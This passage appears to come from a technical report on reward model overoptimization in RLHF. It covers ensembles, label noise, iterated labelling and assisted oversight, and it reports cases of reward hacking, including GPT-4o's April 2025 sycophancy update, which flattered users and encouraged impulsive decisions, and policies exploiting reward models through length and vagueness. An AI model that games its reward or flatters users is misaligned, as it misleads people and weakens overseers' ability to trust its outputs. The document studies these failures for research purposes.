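Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to score the policy with a second reward model. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained one 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one, and scored it with both. A widening gap between the scores is a warning. But the lack of a gap isn't very reassuring, because two reward models built on the same pretrained model are likely to share mistakes.

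Early stopping can't raise the policy's peak quality, and it relies on the overseer noticing the problem. If engineers like long summaries as much as the reward model does, they will keep approving checkpoints as the summaries grow. Debate or critiques might help again here, since an assisted overseer could judge a few hundred outputs during training even if assistance was too expensive for all the labels.

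### Using several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, on a large scale for the time. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

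The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but pairs with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining also overrated each other's choices.

Ensembles of five reward models helped most when the members differed in pretraining. With the largest reward models, the best of 64 Reddit summaries, as chosen by a single reward model, beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. How the scores were combined mattered little, and a plain average was usually the best method or close to it. In reinforcement learning, single reward models led to overoptimization most often, and ensembles with different pretraining least often.

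These figures come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Judgments from PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the data, showed more overoptimization than the T5 model's scores did.

Some faults appeared in the policy with every ensemble, because all the ensemble's members scored them as improvements. On the chatbot task, lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data but roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

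A short calculation shows why adding members has limited value. If each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error over n models is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a matching limit for trained policies. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' shared average reward would produce, so any bias in that average remains.

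Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who had used synthetic labels. Their best ensembles are also expensive to reproduce, since pretraining five large models costs far more than any labelling budget discussed here. A developer could instead build reward models on five models from different companies, but Malik and colleagues found that reward models from outside the policy's lineage trained it poorly. If all five are trained on the same engineers' labels, they will also all learn the engineers' preference for length. Ensembles reduce only the errors that a reward model adds, so correcting errors already in the labels requires better oversight.

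### DeepSeek-R1: a short dose of preference rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first major reasoning model on maths, coding and logic without learned reward models. It used only rules, such as checking the final answer or running the code against tests. DeepSeek wrote in its report on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that it avoided learned reward models because they are prone to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

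Helpfulness has no such rules, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference. To keep the reward model from relying on length, they also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

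Even with this care, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The team had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. A plot in *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, declines.

This is early stopping with an outside test instead of an overseer. A reward model can't distort the results of coding problems, but they only reveal damage to reasoning, so a policy could become more flattering or long-winded without scoring lower. The report also doesn't compare 400 steps with other durations, so the number is a sensible precedent at best. In an earlier stage, DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps and used a KL coefficient of just 0.001, so it relied little on the penalty to keep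 the policy close to its starting point.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of what went wrong.

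The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise.

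OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
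| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process |

The most instructive failure is the A/B test, which relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also the source of the new reward signal, so whatever behaviour that signal had taught the model was likely to score well in the test. The test used new users and conversations but measured the same kind of judgement. The experts were the only independent check that picked up anything, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers looked good. It has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to the process.

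OpenAI published no training curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, where quality first rises and then falls. The labels themselves were probably part of the problem. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would also reward flattery, so a larger reward model or an ensemble would not have helped.

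A later case shows that a bad reward signal can keep affecting models after it is removed. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often because a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the same habit in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it.

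## Whether better labels allow more optimization before quality falls

Correcting the labels used to train a reward model might help in two ways. The trained policy might reach a higher peak quality, or training might be able to run for longer before quality starts to fall. These gains need not occur together. There is decent evidence that removing label mistakes produces a better policy, but much less that it delays the fall in quality.

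### A higher peak or a later one

In the gold-reward formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), d is the square root of the KL divergence, and quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Better labels therefore allow more optimization before quality falls only if they raise the ratio a/b. If they raise both constants in the same proportion, the curve gets taller but peaks at the same d.

The earlier example had a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Suppose better labels raise a by a fifth, either with or without the same rise in b:

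| Labels | a | b | KL divergence at peak | Gain at peak | Gain at a KL divergence of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Better, both constants rise | 0.6 | 0.24 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Better, only a rises | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The two improved curves look almost the same early in training. Both give a gain of 0.60 at a KL divergence of 1, and they give 0.87 and 0.92 at 4. A developer who sees this early improvement might continue training to a KL divergence of 55, which is safe only if a alone has risen. If both parameters have risen, the final gain will be 0.89, about what the original labels gave at their peak, and the money spent on better labels will have brought no improvement.

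Better labels could even make the gain peak earlier in optimization. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.45, the gain peaks at 1.22, well above the original peak, but at a KL divergence of only 7.4. A developer who changes the labels therefore has to find the stopping point again.

Random labeling mistakes might change neither constant if labels were unlimited. They shrink the differences between the reward model's scores but mostly preserve its ranking. Halving every score and training with β = 0.1 has the same ideal solution as using the full scores with β = 0.2, so training settles at an earlier point on the same curve. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it wouldn't be affected. Random mistakes do harm because labels are limited, and a set with mistakes is as useful as a smaller set without them. How much harm they do depends on how fast quality rises with the number of labels.

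### What more labels buy

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derived a law for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Leaving out a constant for how many outputs are relevant to a given prompt, the achievable gain is roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log M})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The smaller of K and log M sets the limit.

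The proof treats the quality of each possible output as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks outputs without regard to quality, so its picks are average. By a standard inequality, a policy K nats away from it can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The t that minimizes this bound gives σ√(2K), which is the limit on how much optimization can raise average quality.

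The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can improve, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can't do better than to pick the best of those 2M. If output quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of them is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean.

A policy can also get close to these limits. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) outputs, they rank those outputs completely. The policy can then take a random subset of about e^K of them and pick the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. The square root reduces the gain by a factor of about 1.4. With enough comparisons, ranking outputs by their share of wins is nearly correct even when the labels are noisy, so the law has the same form.

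Aouad and colleagues tested the law by using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes it from √(log M) for that proxy. The researchers did not train a policy. Their other optimization method reweighted the same sampled answers to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty.

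Under the pure law, more labels increase the gain very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and multiplies the gain by about 1.4. The fitted curves also contain a constant, so the measured increase can differ. Quadrupling a set of 3,000 labels would raise the gain by 8%.

The law also implies that more labels delay the peak, since K should grow in step with log M. With four times as many labels, the peak should come log 4 ≈ 1.4 nats later. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is about log n − 1, that means drawing four times as many samples. More labels therefore bring both benefits, but slowly.

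### Random mistakes and the trained policy

If a share e of labels is wrong at random, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same result. If a random quarter of the developer's 3,000 labels are wrong, the set is worth about 750 correct labels. Under the law, correcting the mistakes would raise the gain by roughly 10%.

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of labels wrong. By the same calculation, 300,000 of these labels are equivalent to about 32,000 correct ones, and the gain should be about 9% lower. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the mistakes fell mostly on pairs that were close in quality. The trend kept its shape, but that doesn't show how much the gain fell. The paper plots the gains for correct and noisy labels but gives no figure for the difference. The difference can't be calculated from the theory either, because the theory's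 upper limit is the same for both and its lower limit contains an unspecified constant that depends on the noise.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on when quality peaks. It repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with small open models, once with correct labels and once with 25% of labels flipped. Best-of-n runs used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Overoptimization was hard to observe in that range with correct labels, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the flipped labels to demonstrate it. This suggests that correct labels delayed the fall in quality or made it gentler. With flipped labels and PPO, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and that penalty lowered quality a lot.

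In their best-of-n experiments, ensembles of five reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones. The second gain is probably so large because the single reward model scored so low with flipped labels, which makes it weak evidence that ensembles repair much of the damage from noise. In direct comparisons, answers chosen by an ensemble that penalized disagreement beat the single model's answers 57% of the time with correct labels and 58% with flipped ones.

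Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how a trained policy changes as the label error rate rises. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot answers. The researchers introduced errors into 5% to 50% of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter policy on each set with DPO, and counted how often the gold model scored its outputs higher than the starting policy's.

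When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for random errors implies a similar pattern. Going from no errors to 10% is like losing about a third of the labels, while going from 40% to 45% is like losing three quarters of those that remain. The trained policy still won more than half the comparisons at 45%, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

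A stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the damage. Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared three kinds of error: label flips at a fixed rate, label flips that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters and the type doesn't. That conclusion is too broad, because none of these errors made labels consistently favour, say, long or confident answers, and all of them would average out with enough data.

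### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Better oversight should mainly remove mistakes that don't average out, and these are worth much more to fix. A small extension of Aouad and colleagues' model gives an idea of how much. Suppose overseers judge quality plus a shared bias, such as a taste for smooth prose, and that the bias is independent of quality and has half its variance. Labels of this kind are wrong on about 20% of pairs. However many labels there are, a policy selected on them gets only

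√(Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(bias))) = √(1/1.5) = 82%

of the gain it would get from correct labels.

With 3,000 labels, removing this bias raises the gain by 22%. If the same 20% of labels were wrong at random, correcting them would raise the gain by only 7%. To get a 22% increase by adding labels, the developer would need 55 times as many, all free of the bias.

In this model, the bias lowers the gain by the same proportion at every KL divergence, so removing it raises peak quality but doesn't change the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. Real biases are less uniform. A preference for length may do little harm among ordinary summaries but a lot once the policy writes much longer ones. Removing a bias like that should also delay the fall in quality, provided that the reward model learns from the corrected labels how to score the longer summaries.

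Two experiments have tested labeling mistakes with more structure than random flips. In the first, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on labels that mark a single answer as good or bad. The experiment kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest, so that each label's chance of being wrong depended on a separate reward model's predictions. The method uses the clean labels to estimate how often the others are wrong for each kind of answer, then adjusts the training loss without relabeling anything.

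For example, suppose that for some kind of answer, overseers label 10% of the safe ones "unsafe" and 30% of the unsafe ones "safe". The adjusted loss counts each "safe" label as 1.17 safe labels minus 0.17 unsafe ones, and each "unsafe" label as 1.5 unsafe labels minus 0.5 safe ones, so the mistakes cancel on average. The adjustment divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so it fails when the rates add up to one or more, which can happen when most overseers misjudge a kind of answer.

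The researchers trained two policies with GRPO against reward models for safety, with and without the adjustment. Higher scores are safer:

| Safety test | Qwen3-8B, unadjusted | Qwen3-8B, adjusted | Llama 3.1 8B, unadjusted | Llama 3.1 8B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.696 |
| FFT | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.582 |
| DAN | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.575 |

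They also trained policies against reward models that used four other ways of handling noise. For both policies and on all three tests, the more accurately a reward model predicted clean labels, the safer the policy trained against it. Accuracy was a much poorer guide in *RewardBench 2*, probably because the reward models there differed in more ways. The six reward models here shared the same underlying model and differed mainly in how they handled noise.

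The gains in safety weren't proportional to the gains in predicting clean labels, though. The weakest of the five corrections achieved more than half of the best one's improvement in predicting clean labels, but only 18% to 29% of the improvement in safety for Qwen3-8B. None of the policies compared was trained with a reward model that learned from entirely clean labels, so the performance gap recovered can't be calculated. The comparison also reports only final scores, which can't show whether a correction raised the peak score or delayed it.

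The second experiment used tasks with checkable answers, where a program compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. With no reward model to average out mistakes, a wrong reference answer affects the policy directly. Some earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 maths problems. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

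The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, and the policy reproduced them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the worse labels. Mistakes with a pattern did less harm here than random ones. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as reference answers, the model ended up worse than it had started. This is a much harsher test than flipping a quarter of the labels, because a random number is almost never the right answer.

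They also tested real human mistakes, in a task where models turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples from a public dataset and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't consistently help. This is good evidence that correcting real mistakes improves a policy, at least when training doesn't use a learned reward model. Both versions trained for ten epochs, so the result doesn't show whether the corrected labels would have allowed longer training before quality fell.

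### Changing only the overseer

A more direct test would collect labels with two methods of oversight while keeping the pairs, the reward model, the algorithm and the starting policy the same. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, particularly ones that compare unaided judgement with debate or critiques, but two come fairly close.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) studied MedCalc-Bench, a dataset in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical risk score. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted values from the notes and scripts did the arithmetic. For the new labels, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro each calculated the score using web search and a code interpreter, and the researchers kept an answer only if at least four agreed. The copies could also answer that the notes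 didn't contain enough information. At least 27% of the original test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning on each set of labels and kept everything else the same. On cases that physicians had labelled, the model trained on the new labels was 13.5 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 10.6 to 16.6). The gap on typical cases is probably smaller, because the physicians had concentrated on cases where the two sets of labels disagreed most. The overseer also changed in several ways at once, with a newer model, more tools and a vote, so it isn't clear which changes helped. As in the maths experiment, the rewards came straight from the labels.

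The other experiment did include a reward model, and almost none of the improvement got through. For *EditScore* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues built reward models for image editing, which judge whether an edited picture follows an instruction without spoiling the rest of the image. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same data, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set, and then used each reward model to train the same image editor. They measured the accuracy of overseers and reward models on pairs that human experts had ranked:

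| | GPT-4.1 as overseer | GPT-5 as overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Trained editor, scored by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Trained editor, scored by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-5 was five points more accurate than GPT-4.1 as an overseer, but the reward model trained on its labels was only 0.1 points more accurate, and the resulting editor was slightly worse. Both evaluators rated that editor lower, so the difference wasn't simply due to GPT-4.1 giving higher scores to the editor trained from its own labels.

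The size of the reward model may explain much of the loss. In the paper's main results, reward models trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 65.9% accuracy with 7 billion parameters, 68.0% with 32 billion and 70.3% with 72 billion. The largest was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 itself, so labels from a better overseer might have improved it. The smallest was well short of GPT-4.1's accuracy and probably couldn't learn the finer distinctions that GPT-5 made. A developer with such a model would do better to pay for a larger one before paying for more accurate labels.

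Luo and colleagues attribute the worse editor to reward variance, citing a theory by Razin and colleagues. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels spread its scores more widely, with a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53. This may be right, but a wider spread isn't enough by itself. GRPO, the family of algorithms they used, divides the scores in each group of outputs by that group's standard deviation, which cancels a simple change of scale. The wider spread would have to reflect clearer differences between edits, not just larger numbers. The two editors' scores also differed by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and the paper gives no error bars. The untrained editor scored 6.28 in the paper's main comparison, so neither trained version seems to have learned much.

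Most studies of assisted oversight don't test its effect on the trained policy. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiment, giving human labellers search engines and AI help improved the reward model, but Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on each version to compare them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured only label accuracy, and warns that better labels don't guarantee better or more robust policies. Debate also failed to help in two of the paper's five pairings of critic and judge. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so training a good critic might achieve much of what a full debate does.

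*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate during training, with a language model as the judge, and reports that this reduces reward hacking. In one of its side experiments, one model solved problems and a second was trained to support or criticize the solutions. The second model learned to tell whether a solution was right reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore recognize a mistake but fail to convince the judge of it, in which case the information is lost before there is any label to learn from.

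## Labelling once or labelling as the policy changes

In offline labelling, engineers label, say, 3,000 summaries before training starts, so they can judge only what the starting policy writes. In online labelling, they keep judging new outputs as the policy changes, and the developer uses their labels to update the reward model.

The choice matters because training causes distribution shift, meaning that the policy's outputs stop resembling those the reward model learned from. Suppose the starting policy writes clumsy summaries of flood reports. Many leave out the engineering risk, and only 2% give a probability that the defences will fail. Among 3,000 labelled pairs, only about one will have a probability in both summaries. The reward model learns to favour summaries that mention the risk and put a figure on it, and the policy learns to write them. Soon nearly every summary is fluent and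 includes a probability, so the reward model needs to judge whether the probability is right, but it has had only about one example to learn that from. Labelling the original pairs more carefully would hardly help, because almost none of them contain two probabilities to compare.

### Two meanings of "online"

Ordinary PPO produces new outputs at every step but scores them with an old reward model, so the policy learns nothing more about what the overseer wants. This causes some confusion about what counts as "online" training. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "online" and "offline". It counts feedback from a fixed reward model as online if the policy receives it in real time, though some researchers call this offline. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) uses "online" for preference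 training that draws on the current policy's outputs, while *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for methods that collect new preferences and update the reward model.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | An earlier policy | The overseer, before training |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | The current policy | A reward model trained on old labels |
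| Online DPO with a fixed judge | The current policy | A judge that doesn't change |
| Online labelling | The current policy or a recent one | The overseer, throughout training |

Online labelling is the only one of these methods that brings in new information from the overseer during training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tries to keep the reward model up to date without new labels from the overseer, by retraining it on comparisons between the updated policy's outputs and the previous policy's. This makes the training data more relevant, but it could reinforce a mistake if the update made the policy worse in a way the old reward model couldn't detect.

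### Labelling in rounds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* needed labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and collected them throughout training, while the agent practised and the reward model trained. When the experimenters instead collected every comparison at the start, the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Beginners at Pong mostly miss the ball, so early clips probably contain a lot of evidence that missing is bad and little about how to win.

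*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) tried continuous labelling with text, which gave the best results on summarization but was hard to run. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all depended on one another, so the researchers couldn't easily debug one part at a time. They also found it harder to check label quality. They recommended working in batches instead: collect labels, train the reward model, train the policy, then collect more labels on the new policy's outputs. Because human labels are expensive, there are few enough that a developer can retrain the reward model from scratch on all of them each time.

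*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new labels as the policy changed while developing an early assistant. The team had found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of labelled pairs in that range. Roughly every week, crowdworkers talked to the team's best policies and chose between answers. The team added these choices to the existing labels, then trained new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, the team gave crowdworkers several saved versions at once.

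Bai and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which outputs were labelled when the number of labels stayed the same. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between outputs of their early models. They trained another on an equally large set, with a third from the early models, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from policies trained in the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is good evidence that labels on later outputs are more useful, but it comes from one pair of runs and doesn't separate the benefit of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-n sampling.

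The newer outputs were also harder to judge. The final reward model chose the same answer as the crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from the weekly rounds. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain much of the decline. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, probably for the overseer as well. Critiques and debate may therefore help more in later rounds than in the first.

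Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), in weekly batches that included outputs from the latest versions of the model. It trained five successive versions with RLHF. Version 3 learned only from version 2's outputs and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best outputs from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

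### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as rarely stopping after one pass. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* calls most RLHF offline, which seems truer of published research than of RLHF at large companies.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give an unusually detailed account from a developer. They trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, Meta collected conversations from users and testers, and annotators compared possible replies. The team added the new labels to the old ones and retrained the reward model. They published the accuracy of four reward models from late 2024 on four batches of labels:

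| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's margin over guessing fell from 22.5 points to 7.2 on the next batch, dated 25 days later. These labels came from conversations that had already taken place. When annotators instead chatted with the characters themselves, the same reward model scored between 50% and 51.3% on the later batches, barely better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored most of the accuracy and reduced accuracy on older batches only slightly. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping the labelling instructions nearly the same throughout.

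The shift in the policy's output distribution can't be the only cause, because the users, their requests and the product changed too. But a developer has to cope with all of these changes, and the reward model became nearly useless in only 25 days.

Frequent retraining didn't prevent overoptimization either. According to the reward models, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a test with real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. These thresholds are based on very few versions, so they may not suit other developers. The labels also measured how engaging a reply was, which can differ from how good it was for the user, and collecting newer labels doesn't correct that difference.

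Another of the team's experiments suggests that newer prompts help even without new judgements. The team trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest model's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% greater depth of engagement.

### Four rounds of labelling, retraining and optimizing

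*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated labelling under controlled conditions. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds and used a 160-million-parameter proxy in some.

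Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The average scores did not show all of the remaining difference between the proxy and gold rewards. Wolf and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions grew closer at first, then diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point.

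#### Which labels to keep

The researchers compared training the reward model on all the labels so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Using all the labels worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, that dataset had four times as many labels as the others, so some of its advantage came from quantity.

The smaller sets better isolate the effect of fresh labels. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 labels withstood optimization much better than the first round's reward model, which had also trained on 1,000 labels. Both policies started from the same point, so the improvement must have come from using outputs from a different source for labelling. A developer deciding whether to pay for four rounds instead of one large batch would also need to see a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the starting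 policy, which the study doesn't include. Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets partly fills this gap and favours labelling in rounds.

#### Which reward model to use

Each round produces another reward model, and the policy can train against the latest one or a combination. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights, and taking the lowest score. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores or the weights was no better overall than using the latest reward model. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both nearly matched pooling the labels by round four. Combining scores means running every old reward model during training, so pooling the labels seems simpler unless retraining takes a great deal of compute.

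#### Where to restart the policy

Starting each round from the base policy gave the most reliable results. A restarted policy hasn't learned to exploit the earlier reward models' mistakes, and it trains against a reward model that has seen labelled examples of those exploits. A policy that continues from the previous round keeps the exploits it learned. It may also write nearly the same answer every time, which leaves no better answer for the improved reward model to reinforce. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

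Restarting is also limiting, because it discards whatever useful things the policy has learned and repeats much of the computing. The final policy can improve only as far as one training run takes it, however many rounds came before. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that averages the weights of the policy at the start and end of the previous round:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous result

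If η is 1, training continues from the latest policy, and smaller values undo part of the last round. This method improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. By round four, it still performed worse than restarting. Meta also started each RLHF version of *Llama 2* from the base model, and carried progress over through the training data.

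It isn't clear that more rounds would remove the problem. Ideally, the process would reach a stable reward model, one that wouldn't change if a policy were trained against it and it were then retrained on that policy's outputs. A known proof guarantees convergence to such a point, but it requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition. With a KL penalty as weak as the one in this experiment, raising one output's reward by 0.001 would multiply its odds by about 22,000 under ideal training. Real training stops well short of that, but a slight correction to the reward model could still shift the policy to new outputs, on which the reward model makes different mistakes.

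These were very small models, and the simulated labels contained no overseer mistakes for pooling to preserve.

### Updating continuously instead of starting again

Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to the policy's current outputs but require more retraining. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) avoided the repeated retraining by updating the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 labels. They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated the overseer with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared three schedules: collecting all the labels first, retraining both models from scratch every 25,600 labels, and updating both continuously. For the same number of labels, the two schedules that used fresh outputs produced much better policies than collecting all the labels first.

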